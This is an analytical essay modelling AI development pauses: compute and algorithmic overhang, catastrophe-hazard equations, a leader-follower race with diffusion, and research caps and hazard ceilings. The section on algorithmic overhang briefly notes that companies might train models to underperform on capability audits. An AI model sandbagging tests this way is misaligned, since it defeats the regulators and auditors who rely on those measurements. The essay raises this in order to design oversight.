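The project worries more about long international agreements than about a domestic pause. An agreement could keep large amounts of compute out of capability research, and this "dry tinder" could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed, so the project's *AI 2040* scenario includes a mechanism called mutually assured compute destruction.

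### Four times the compute, twice the speed

In Gan's takeoff model, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute. After a twelve-month pause, the lab has four times as much compute. If it gives capability research the same share as before, that research restarts at twice its old speed.

This advantage shrinks as development continues. At any given level of capability, the delayed lab has the same fixed amount of extra research capacity, which matters less as total capacity grows. By Gan's equations, the lab is still 35 percent faster at the end of the takeoff period than it would have been without the delay. It covers the whole capability range in about 11 months instead of 18, and the dangerous upper half in 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

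The twelve-month pause therefore delays the end of the takeoff period by only 5.2 months. It still uses up a full year of any lead over a rival, because the first new system after the restart arrives twelve months late.

### A pause that teaches nothing can still lower the risk

If safety research achieves nothing and the lab repeats its original path, any pause raises the risk. In Gan's model, however, an early pause followed by a faster restart lowers the probability of catastrophe, even if the research still achieves nothing.

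A twelve-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, H, because the first system is fairly safe. After the restart, the lab spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous systems, which reduces H by 0.201. Total step hazard stays the same, as it does at any speed in this model. The net effect is that H falls by 0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 70.3 percent.

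In effect, the lab spends less time with dangerous systems and more time with a much safer one. This stops being a good trade once the system the lab has paused on is dangerous too. Gan puts the turning point at month 12.8. The figures below for pauses after month 0 are new calculations from the same equations.

| Start of a twelve-month pause | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard saved after the restart | Catastrophe probability |
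|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.028 | 0.201 | 70.3% |
| Month 6 | 0.062 | 0.242 | 70.1% |
| Month 12 | 0.212 | 0.267 | 73.6% |
| Month 15 | 0.616 | 0.246 | 82.7% |

As the pause starts later, the hazard it saves changes little, but the hazard of waiting grows more than twentyfold. With a 36-month takeoff, the turning point moves to month 30, and a pause at the start lowers the risk by only 2.3 points.

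The result holds only if most of the danger lies at high levels of capability. If state hazard were the same at every level, only the length of the takeoff period would matter. The pause would make that period end 5.2 months later, adding 5.2 months of danger.

This is a strange argument for pausing, because all the benefit comes from the extra compute. A lab that had four times as many chips at the beginning would do slightly better by starting at once. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, people are safer if they leave a dangerous range of technology quickly.

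### When research works, the overhang takes back part of the gain

When safety research is productive, a faster restart has a disadvantage because it leaves less time for that research during the dangerous period. If the lab repeats its original path after a year's pause, its final system benefits from twelve extra months of safety research, which cut its hazard by 64 percent at the usual safety effort and the fitted yield. If the lab instead restarts with all its new compute, the final system benefits from only 5.2 extra months, which cut its hazard by 36 percent.

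The next table shows the probability of catastrophe after a twelve-month pause at the start, for different amounts of compute growth during the pause. After the pause, compute again doubles every six months, and capability research gets its usual half. These are new calculations from Gan's equations, except for the two corner figures already given for the no-learning case and the figures for a repeated path.

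| Lab's compute at the restart | Research teaches nothing | Usual safety effort | Research compute moves to safety during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before (repeats its original path) | 75.7% | 40% | 15% |
| Twice as much | 73.1% | 46% | 18% |
| Four times as much | 70.3% | 52% | 20% |

More compute at the restart lowers the risk in the first column and raises it in the other two. In the middle column, a fourfold overhang cancels about a third of the 35-point reduction in risk that the pause would otherwise achieve. The risk is still much lower with the pause, at 52 percent, than at full speed, at 75 percent. On these assumptions, the overhang is a fairly weak reason to reject the pause, though it is a reason to manage the restart carefully.

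### If haste makes each step more dangerous

These figures don't account for the earlier objection that developers who hurry skip their checks, which makes each step more dangerous. That omission matters more when the restart is fast.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making monthly step hazard proportional to speed raised to an exponent, ζ (zeta). The danger per unit of capability is then proportional to

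speed^(ζ − 1).

The tables above use an exponent of 1. Faster progress raises the total step hazard if the exponent is higher and reduces it if the exponent is lower.

If the exponent is 1.5 and the lab advances at twice its old speed throughout, each unit of capability carries √2 times as much step hazard, an increase of 41 percent. At the fitted yield, offsetting that increase takes ln(1.41)/0.0861, or about four months of ordinary safety research. This new calculation combines the two papers and overstates the problem, since the restarted lab is twice as fast only at the beginning. With the speeds from Gan's equations, total step hazard rises by about 19 percent, which two months of research would offset.

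The same method gives the probability of catastrophe after a twelve-month pause at the start, with a fourfold increase in compute. The hazards at full speed are the same in every row, so the risk without a pause is 75 percent in all of them.

| Exponent on speed | Research teaches nothing | Usual safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 73.9% | 55% |
| 2 | 77.7% | 59% |

If people learn nothing from research during the pause, the pause starts to raise the risk at an exponent of about 1.64. At that exponent, doubling the speed makes each step about 56 percent more dangerous, which seems quite possible for developers who are rushing. With ordinary safety research at the fitted yield, the exponent would have to reach about 3.7, where doubling the speed makes each step more than six times as dangerous. The case against an overhang is therefore strongest when people have learned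 little during the pause.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a reason why haste could be less harmful than the exponent suggests. Their planner responds to faster progress by giving up more consumption for safety. Once the planner has begun making such sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

Here γ (gamma) is the planner's risk aversion, and β (beta) measures how strongly the hazard falls when the planner gives up consumption. With γ = 1.5, as in their earlier example, the limit is above 3 because they assume β is greater than 1.

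This depends on safety measures that protect against several dangers at once. The two economists give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works for any number of biological experiments, unlike safety equipment that every laboratory needs for itself. In AI, a good method for detecting deception might protect many projects, but testing each new model takes time and staff. Companies hurrying to use stockpiled chips are also unlikely to behave like a planner who takes extra care when progress speeds up.

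Both models have a more basic problem for studying an overhang, which is that they assume capability rises smoothly, only faster after the restart. A company with a year's worth of new chips and methods might instead put them all into one training run and skip several generations of models. This would remove the state hazard at the skipped levels, since nobody would operate those systems, but researchers would lose the chance to find problems in them before facing much stronger ones. The step hazard formula can't give a useful estimate for such a jump, because an instantaneous jump has infinite speed and, for any exponent above 1, infinite hazard.

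### Restarting at the old pace

A regulator could prevent the fast restart without destroying any chips, by limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research after the pause. In Gan's model, the limit after a twelve-month pause would be 12.5 percent, the same as in the policy described earlier, and the lab would follow its original path a year late.

The exponent no longer matters, because the lab crosses each level at its original speed. The limit also does only modest harm if it turns out to have been unnecessary. In the table of restarts, holding research compute down after a year's pause lowers the risk by 12 points if ordinary safety research works at the fitted yield, and raises it by about 5 points if that research achieves nothing.

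Gan assumes that the lab obeys the rule, which is a strong assumption. The rule has to last for the whole 18 months of development after the pause, and throughout that time the lab could double its speed by moving chips from customers back to research. A breach would also be harder to detect than one during the pause, when any frontier training would be a violation. After the pause, auditors would have to distinguish permitted research from forbidden research on chips that can do either.

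The AI Futures Project would give auditors extensive access inside the companies to check that compute reported as serving customers is used for that. It also wants companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data, since either would let the compute that serves customers secretly contribute to research. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. Companies would still be strongly tempted to cheat, particularly if each suspected that the others were cheating.

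If a rule limits only the share of compute that goes to research, a lab can still do more research by buying more chips. Doubling its total compute at the same share would raise its research speed by 41 percent. Gan points to a similar problem with environmental rules that limit pollution per unit of output, which can lead producers to increase their output. Limiting the amount of research compute, rather than its share, would avoid the problem.

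However, a limit on compute does not by itself deal with an algorithmic overhang. If researchers found methods during the pause that made each chip twice as productive, the lab would need only half its old research compute to stay on its old path. The regulator would have to notice this and tighten the limit. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjusting the compute rules accordingly. Companies might train their models to do badly on these tests, but the project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training the models further on the tested tasks.

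### How fast would chips and methods accumulate?

Gan's fourfold increase in compute is an assumption based on a 2022 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who found that the compute used to train machine-learning models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. That rate is for training runs, which can grow faster than a company's total stock of chips if the company devotes a larger share of its chips to each run. It also comes from a period without a pause.

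Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, so the model doesn't show whether a pause would reduce investment in chips. There are reasons to expect that it would. Companies buy chips partly to train better models, and a pause would remove that use. A rule that sends all compute to customers would also immediately raise their share of the lab's total from 45 percent to 100 percent, which could lower prices and the demand for new chips.

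Other incentives would keep investment up. Companies would still earn money from their existing models, and a company that knew when the pause would end would have good reason to stockpile chips for that date. A credible limit on research compute after the pause would weaken that reason, so it might shrink the overhang as well as reduce its effects.

Slower growth in compute would make a pause either less or more protective, depending on the safety yield. If research yields no safety gains, the same calculation as before shows that a year's pause at the start lowers the risk only if compute grows by more than about 22 percent during it, equivalent to doubling every three and a half years. If research works, having less compute at the restart makes the pause more protective.

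Evidence suggests that better algorithms could add a good deal to the overhang. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that, in computer vision, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months, with wide uncertainty. At that rate, a year of progress has the same effect as 2.5 times as much compute. Combined with four times as many chips, the effect on the first training run after the pause would be that of ten times as much compute as before. If better algorithms sped up research as extra chips do, the lab would restart at about 3.2 times its old speed instead of twice.

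That is probably an upper bound for a pause that bans large training runs, because the benefits of some methods only appear at large scale. Computer vision may also be a poor guide to today's frontier models. But the estimate could be too low if companies used their existing AI systems to search for better algorithms during the pause, which a ban limited to training would allow.

The effect of a longer pause is much more uncertain. If compute doubled every two years during a ten-year pause, a lab would restart with 32 times as much compute and move at 5.7 times its old speed. If it doubled every six months, the lab would have about a million times as much compute, though that figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

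### Other ways a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists the overhang as one of fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He adds that people would have had no chance to adapt to weaker AI systems before the much stronger ones arrived. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run dangerous models, and governments can no longer control them. The price of computation has historically halved every two to three years, so a decade of waiting could make the hardware for a given task ten to thirty times cheaper even without better algorithms.

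Several of his other concerns are about safety efforts. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. If campaigners call for a pause, fail to get one, and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to warnings. The campaign could provoke AI companies into playing down the risks and cutting safety researchers off from money and influence. It could also turn violent and make compromise impossible.

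Some harms on the list could occur even if the pause made AI safer. A long pause could cause a recession that makes people see the world as a struggle over limited resources. Governments might enforce the pause with surveillance that they keep after it ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent and deprive people of the benefits of superintelligence. An overhang makes this more likely, because a government that expects capabilities to jump suddenly when the pause ends has a reason to keep extending it. Meanwhile, people would remain exposed to the dangers of existing AI, which more advanced systems might have helped reduce.

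Bostrom doesn't estimate the probability of any of these outcomes, and he mentions that calls for a pause could also help, for example by increasing funding for safety research. His list is therefore more useful for designing a pause than for judging its overall effect.

His remaining concern is that others could keep advancing frontier AI while the most careful developers pause. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries, or go underground. An exemption for national security would shift it to the military, which may be less open and do less competent work on alignment. Calls for a pause could also convince governments that AI is strategically vital and intensify the competition between them, and an agreement to stop could lead some countries to cheat and others to accuse them of cheating.

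## What happens if the leader pauses and a rival does not?

Most of the calculations so far model a single lab, so the frontier stops when that lab does. If one country pauses, the others can keep advancing, and their systems can cause a catastrophe too.

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country to Gan's takeoff model. The leader behaves like the single lab in Gan's model. The follower starts six months behind and keeps developing at full speed whatever the leader does. The case where the follower can also choose to pause comes later.

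### How the follower advances

The follower's monthly gain in capability is

own research + d·(F − F_B),

where F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. Own research speeds up as the follower gets more compute and better AI, as it does for the leader. The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. Each month diffusion closes a fraction d of the gap between them (d now stands for this rate). The follower's companies might train their models on the outputs of the leader's models, which is called distillation, or they might adopt or steal its algorithms. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from the United States in these ways.

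The raw lead is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped. A raw lead measured while both countries are advancing doesn't show the catch-up time, because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer.

### Why a six-month lead can last a year

Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G, and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, a. The gap shrinks by a plus d times whatever gap remains, so after t months it is

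(G + a/d)·e^(−dt) − a/d.

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. If u = dG/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops, the catch-up time is

T* = ln(1 + u)/d.

If the follower had been keeping pace until then, it was moving at speed a + dG, and the raw lead is G/(a + dG). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

(1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u.

This ratio is 1 without diffusion and rises as diffusion supplies more of the follower's progress.

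For example, suppose the follower is six units of capability behind and gains one unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader then pauses, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six months implied by its initial speed, because it has less to copy each month as the gap shrinks. After six months, it is still 1.9 units behind and moving at less than half its original speed.

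This table applies the formula to other cases. The figures are new calculations.

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time, 4-month raw lead | 6-month raw lead | 8-month raw lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 months | 6.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 8.3 months | 11.1 months |
| 80% | 8.0 months | 12.1 months | 16.1 months |
| 90% | 10.2 months | 15.4 months | 20.5 months |

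Nobody has measured how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The two-country model's estimate is based on the AI Futures Project's judgments that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A six-month lead would take a year to close only if diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress. The share would have to be 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

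The full model also lets the follower's compute and AI improve during the catch-up. Diffusion then supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. On its own, the follower advances at 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same date and capability, a speed the leader could reach with 1.7 percent of its compute. If Chinese researchers are more capable than this assumes, the follower would catch a halted leader in less than a year.

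### A year's pause by the leader alone

If both countries race at full speed, the global probability of catastrophe is 80 percent, compared with 75 percent for the leader alone. Of those 80 points, 67 come from catastrophes that start with the leader's systems and 13 from those that start with the follower's. These figures assume that all danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period.

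If the leader pauses for twelve months at the start, moves its research compute to safety, and then resumes with all the chips it has gained, the global probability of catastrophe falls to 29 percent. The leader accounts for 19 points of that and the follower for 10. With a single lab and no rival, the same pause left a 20 percent risk, so the rival adds only nine points.

The follower adds so little risk because its danger begins late. When the leader pauses, the follower has not yet reached AI that fully automates software engineering, and in the model its systems carry no catastrophe hazard until then. It reaches that point in month 12, as the pause ends. The leader then restarts at twice its old speed and finishes in month 23. By then, according to the model's equations, the follower has covered only about 30 percent of the capability range, so it has not reached the levels where most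 of the danger lies.

The leader also has to use the pause for safety work. If it gives all its compute to customers during the pause, the global probability of catastrophe only falls to 71 percent. A slower takeoff also makes the pause less effective. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed, the best unilateral pause starts in month 14.8 and lowers the risk from 87 percent to 49 percent.

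Twelve months is the longest the leader can pause without losing its lead, but a longer pause could still make the world safer. If the leader waits 36 months, the follower passes it, but then has nobody to copy and depends on its own slow research. When the leader restarts, it overtakes the follower and finishes first, in month 39.6. The global probability of catastrophe is then about 14 percent, half the probability after a twelve-month pause, according to a new calculation from the same equations. A government might still refuse to spend two years behind a rival, and the result depends on the follower being as weak as the model assumes.

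### What if the rival runs to completion?

These results depend on the closure rule, the assumption about whether the first country to complete the takeoff period ends the danger from the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* compares two rules. The figures above use first-arrival closure, under which the danger from both countries ends as soon as one completes the takeoff period. Under independent closure, the follower remains dangerous until it completes the takeoff period itself, and the leader's twelve-month pause lowers the global probability of catastrophe only from 99 percent to 94 percent.

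The difference is so large because most of the follower's danger comes after the leader has finished. With the pause, the follower completes the takeoff period in about month 32, nine months after the leader. It spends those months crossing the most dangerous levels of capability, and it crosses them slowly, since it has less and less to copy and its own research is weak. Its safety research is also only half as productive as the leader's. In those nine months it adds about 2.5 to the cumulative hazard, H, which by itself would mean a 92 percent chance of catastrophe. (The timing and the hazard are new calculations from the model's equations, which also reproduce the published 94 percent.)

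The pause raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from about 1 percent to 6 percent, and it removes at least as much cumulative hazard as it does under first-arrival closure. The five-point fall in catastrophe risk therefore understates the pause's effect, but so much hazard remains that a catastrophe is still very likely.

First-arrival closure holds only if the leader can immediately end the danger from a rival state's program. The paper's example is a defensive intervention. The leader's AI might disable the rival's systems, or protect everyone well enough that a loss of control in the rival's country could no longer become irreversible. The leader would have to trust its own AI enough to use it this way, and its government would have to be willing to act. AI that outperforms top human experts might be capable of this, but it's a lot to expect on the day such a system is finished.

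Independent closure requires the leader's achievement to make no difference to the follower's safety. The follower would carry on, neither deterred nor helped, and the leader's defenses would protect no one from the follower's systems. That also seems too extreme if the leader has AI that can do nearly all cognitive work better than human experts.

A more realistic assumption is that the leader could end the danger after some delay. This table's two middle rows are new calculations from the same equations.

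| When the follower's danger ends | Both race | Leader pauses for a year | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the leader finishes | 80% | 29% | 51 points |
| 3 months later | 86% | 45% | 41 points |
| 6 months later | 94% | 71% | 23 points |
| When the follower finishes, about 9 months later | 99% | 94% | 5 points |

The leader's pause keeps most of its benefit if the leader needs three months to make the follower safe, but less than half if it needs six, because the follower's hazard rises steeply toward the end of its development.

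### Making the rival's development safer

The 94 percent also depends on the assumption that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's, and the paper offers no evidence for this. The next table shows two alternatives, both under independent closure.

| Follower's safety work | Both race | Leader pauses for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half as productive as the leader's | 99% | 94% |
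| As productive as the leader's usual safety work | 94% | 62% |
| Half as productive, but the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress | 94% | 47% |

The third row is an alternative to the second and doesn't build on it. Adopting the leader's findings helps more after a pause because the leader has learned so much. It finishes with about 3.2 units of safety knowledge, mostly gained during the pause, and half of that is 1.6 units. Doubling the productivity of the follower's own research adds only about 1.3 units by month 30.

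Either pausing or sharing safety knowledge alone lowers the risk by five percentage points, while doing both lowers it by 52. The combined effect is so much larger because the probability of catastrophe does not fall in proportion to hazard. By the calculation above, the race has a cumulative hazard of about 5.1. Pausing or sharing alone removes about 2.3, which still leaves a catastrophe very likely. Doing both removes about 4.5, leaving a 47 percent risk.

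This gives the leader a reason to share its safety findings even with a competitor. It could do so by publishing safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposes, though findings that also advance capability might help the follower catch up sooner. The two-country model excludes that side effect by assuming that safety knowledge doesn't change how fast either country advances. Sharing also helps only if the follower applies what it learns, and a government trying to catch up may ignore methods that are expensive or slow development down.

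### Buying the leader more time

The leader could pause for longer if its government slowed the follower's research or limited diffusion. For small cuts, the catch-up formula implies that each 1 percent cut in the follower's own research adds about 1 percent of the raw lead to the catch-up time. Each 1 percent cut in diffusion adds about 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead.

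With a six-month raw lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, a 10 percent cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. With an eight-month raw lead and the same catch-up time, the cut in research would add about 0.8 months and the cut in diffusion about 0.4. Restricting chips therefore matters more if the follower does much of its own research, while security matters more if it mostly copies.

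*Agreements Have a Clock* also tests larger changes in the full model, using first-arrival closure.

| Change to the follower | Longest pause that keeps the lead | Catastrophe probability, 12-month pause | Catastrophe probability, longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.4 months | 28% | 24% |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
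| Diffusion rate halved | 15.2 months | 25% | 18% |

Limits on the follower's chips would produce roughly the results in the second or third row, and better protection of the leader's algorithms roughly those in the fourth. Even halving diffusion lengthens the pause by only about three months, but that accounts for seven of the 11 points by which the risk falls. The rest comes from the follower being further behind. The paper doesn't estimate how much these measures would cost or whether a government could carry them out.

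Stolen models are a harder problem. The formula assumes that knowledge spreads gradually, but a rival who steals the parameters of the leader's best model cuts the catch-up time to zero, however large the lead was. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from being secure against hackers working for a state, so China might acquire superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when superhuman AI arrives. In the two-country model, pausing always uses up the lead because security doesn't improve during the pause.

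### How large is the lead?

The AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months is a judgment. The closest measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which their developers keep private. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American, so the lag between open-weight and closed models roughly indicates the lag between the two countries.

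In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the closed model's. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

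The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimize more aggressively for the public ones. The leading closed labs also don't always release their best models. This second point is particularly important for a pause because the takeoff model concerns the systems companies use for their own research, and an American company could be months ahead of its latest public release.

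The gap in hacking ability is similar. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, was four to seven months behind the closed frontier. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated multi-step attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute gives less weight to the second result because it comes from fewer tests.

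For most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months, so open-weight models seem to have been catching up. It warns that the result doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. It also says the tests don't support conclusions about other abilities. The tests probably understate the open-weight models' abilities slightly, because the testers didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

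Later results don't show the gap continuing to narrow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in hacking. In a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

Government evaluators describe the gap as more serious. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was still "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that when the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. A wide gap in scores can reflect a lag of only a few months if the frontier has recently moved quickly.

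The Decoder also suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. If so, the follower's lag could differ a lot between abilities, depending on how easily it can copy each one, but the two-country model has a single gap and a single diffusion rate. The ability that matters most in that model is automating AI research, which none of these tests measures directly.

Overall, the measurements fit a raw lead of four to eight months. They provide no direct evidence of how long a rival would take to catch up with a paused leader, because they all compare a follower with a leader that was still advancing. The AI Futures Project's estimate that catching up would take a year depends on how much progress China would lose if it had no new American models to copy. Researchers might learn something about that loss by checking whether Chinese progress slows when American companies restrict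 access to their models.

Whether the rival also pauses makes a large difference, even if the rival itself causes no catastrophe. Without diffusion, a leader that is six months ahead can pause for only six months before the follower catches up. Under the single-lab formulas, a six-month pause at the start of the takeoff period leaves the leader's own risk at about 43 percent, compared with 20 percent after a one-year pause.

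## What do partial pauses and slowdowns do when rivals keep going?

In the pauses described so far, the leader stops all capability research for a time. Many rules a government might adopt would restrict only part of a lab's work, and some would take effect only once systems become dangerous.

### The partial measures

- A research cap limits the share of compute that goes to capability research, which is 50 percent at full speed.
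- A minimum safety share reserves compute for safety research. It can come from customers or from capability research.
- A ceiling on monthly hazard lets the lab advance freely until its hazard reaches a limit. The lab then slows just enough to stay at the limit, and moves the freed compute to safety research.
- A lag on research models lets the lab use only older models for AI research, although customers can have the newest ones.
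- A customer-only pause sends all compute to customers for a fixed time, with none for research of either kind.

Auditors could enforce a cap or a minimum share with the compute checks described earlier. They would need to know which model did the research to enforce a lag, and they would need to estimate the hazard itself to enforce a ceiling. The AI Futures Project would average the estimates of several outside assessors. Its example limit of 1 percent a month per company is very loose by the standards of other industries. The group points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

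*Agreements Have a Clock* tests these rules on a leading country whose rival starts six months behind and keeps racing. The danger from both countries ends when the first of them to finish the takeoff period does so. The leader-alone figures in this table are new calculations from Gan's equations, except for 75, 65 and 68 percent.

| Rule for the leader | Risk, leader alone | Global risk, follower racing | Points that start with the leader | Points that start with the follower |
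|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 80% | 67 | 13 |
| 2.5% for research, usual 5% for safety | 30% | 57% | 24 | 33 |
| 5% for research, 25% for safety | 12% | 41% | 11 | 31 |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 46% | 57% | 41 | 16 |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 65% | 97% | 49 | 47 |
| Lag on research models | 68% | 87% | 51 | 36 |
| Twelve-month customer-only pause | 63% | 71% | 53 | 18 |

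(The last two columns don't always add up exactly because of rounding. The leader-alone figure for the customer-only pause assumes a start in month 10, one of the dates Gan uses.)

The ceiling and the lag reduce the leader's own risk, but the ceiling raises global risk by 17 points and the lag raises it by 7. The other rules lower both the leader's risk and global risk. If the follower instead stays dangerous until it finishes, global risk is at least 83 percent under every rule in the table, and the two research caps still do best.

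### Why late delay backfires

Even without a rival, the ceiling does little to lower the leader's risk because it limits the hazard in each month but not the number of months. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month. The leader reaches it in month 13.1, with an accumulated hazard of about 0.2, and stays there until it finishes in month 30, which adds another 0.83. The total corresponds to a risk of roughly 65 percent.

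The follower makes this much worse. The ceiling begins to slow the leader about 35 percent of the way through the capability range, and the leader takes almost 17 months to cover the rest. Meanwhile the follower, which has no ceiling and learns about safety at half the leader's usual rate, keeps copying and gets close to the leader at the highest levels of capability. After 30 months at that rate, its safety knowledge reduces its hazard by a factor of only 3.6. According to Gan's hazard formula, a system at the top of the range would then have a state hazard of about 0.78 a month, sixteen times what the leader's rule allows.

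At full speed, the leader would have finished in month 18, which under this closure rule would also have ended the risk from the follower. The ceiling lowers the leader's monthly risk of causing a catastrophe but gives the follower an extra year in which it could cause one.

The lag has the same defect, because most of the delay comes late in the takeoff period, when the follower can copy very capable systems. The AI Futures Project likes that the lag slows development most when takeoff is fast. The public would also probably get each model before the company could use it for AI research.

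A research cap delays the leader by even longer, but mostly while its systems are weak. With 5 percent of compute for research, the leader reaches the middle of the capability range in month 29 and the top in month 33, so it spends only four months in the upper half. Before it reaches the upper half, the follower has little dangerous capability to copy. The cap still raises the follower's contribution from 13 points to 31, but it lowers the leader's from 67 to 11.

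If the leader uses compute from customers for safety work, all its capabilities still arrive on their original dates, so the follower gets no closer than it would in an ordinary race. The follower's contribution to catastrophe risk rises slightly, from 13 points to 16, because the leader is less likely to have caused a catastrophe first.

These results count against the AI Futures Project's view that time is most valuable late in takeoff. The project acknowledges that if companies can't prevent theft and distillation, more time at lower capability levels might be better because rivals would have less to copy. It also suggests loosening the risk limit if China accelerates. If safety research became more productive as AI improved, the leader would be safer during those months, but this would help with the follower's 47 points only if the follower adopted the results or the leader finished sooner.

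### How slowly can the leader go?

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely, provided it moves at least as fast as the follower could without copying. Suppose the leader advances at a constant speed ν (nu). The gap between the countries, G, then changes each month by

ν − a − dG,

where a is the follower's own research speed and d is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes. The gap settles where these terms balance:

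G = (ν − a)/d.

The follower never catches up if ν is larger than a, because copying becomes less useful as the gap narrows. If ν is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes the leader unless the leader finishes first.

In the earlier example, the follower was six units behind and gained 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader slows from one unit a month to half a unit, the gap shrinks and levels off at 2.25 units. If the leader then stopped completely, the follower would catch up in about seven months, compared with twelve before the slowdown. A leader that slows down can therefore stay ahead but have much less time to pause in response to a surprise.

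In the full model, the follower's own research moves at 13.1 percent of the leader's full speed, so by the square-root rule the leader can match it with

50% × 0.131² = 0.86%

of its compute. A share of 0.85 percent is just enough if the leader only has to stay ahead until it finishes. The follower draws level at that moment, in month 46.9. With a share of 0.5 percent and a quarter of its compute on safety, the leader loses its lead after about 20 months.

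Slowing as much as possible without losing the lead leaves more risk than a somewhat smaller slowdown. The slowest pace that keeps the lead, a research share of 0.85 percent with the usual 5 percent for safety, leaves a global risk of 72 percent, and 59 points of that come from the follower. If the objective includes a small penalty for later arrival, the best constant research share that keeps the lead with the usual safety effort is 2.5 percent, which leaves a risk of 57 percent. Cutting research further would increase the risk from the follower by more than it reduced the risk from the leader.

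The minimum is this low because the model assumes the follower relies heavily on copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* also considers followers that start with the same six-month lag but do more of their own research. If diffusion supplies 41 percent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 percent, its own research moves at 42 percent of the leader's speed. By the same formula, the leader needs about 9 percent of its compute for research, so a 5 percent cap would no longer guarantee its lead. If the follower copies nothing, the minimum is 25 percent.

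### When one company slows down

A government could impose a rule on every lab in its country, but a company acting alone can't. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs with equal compute and no foreign rival. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and each lab causes a third of the danger when they move at the same speed. If they survive, one of them also wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08.

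The model calculates how much safety a lab must gain before it will accept a month's delay. The delay reduces the present value of its future profits by 0.25 percent. It also reduces the lab's chance of winning the prize, which lowers its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent. The total loss is 2.75 percent. But the lab causes only a third of the industry's danger, so it counts only a third of what a month's delay would save if every lab waited. It therefore waits only if that saving in cumulative hazard is at least

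3 × 2.75% = 8.25% a month.

If a rule instead makes all three labs wait together, none loses ground to the others, and each benefits from the whole reduction in hazard. They should then accept any month of delay that saves more than 0.25 percent.

The competing labs use 50 percent of their compute for research and face a 75 percent risk. If they all followed the rule that maximizes their joint profits, they would use 0.06 percent for research, the takeoff period would stretch to 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent. If the prize no longer depended on speed, labs acting separately would use 0.33 percent for research and face a 12 percent risk. If they still competed for the prize but counted their own danger in full, they would use 3.1 percent and face a 33 percent risk.

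These figures aren't evidence that commercial rivalry causes today's pace, because the strength of the competition was set so that the labs would spend 50 percent on research. The common rule also leaves out other countries. At a research share of 0.06 percent, the follower in the two-country model would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months.

The next table compares one lab's restraint with the same restriction on all three.

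| Research share under restraint | What the other two labs choose | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
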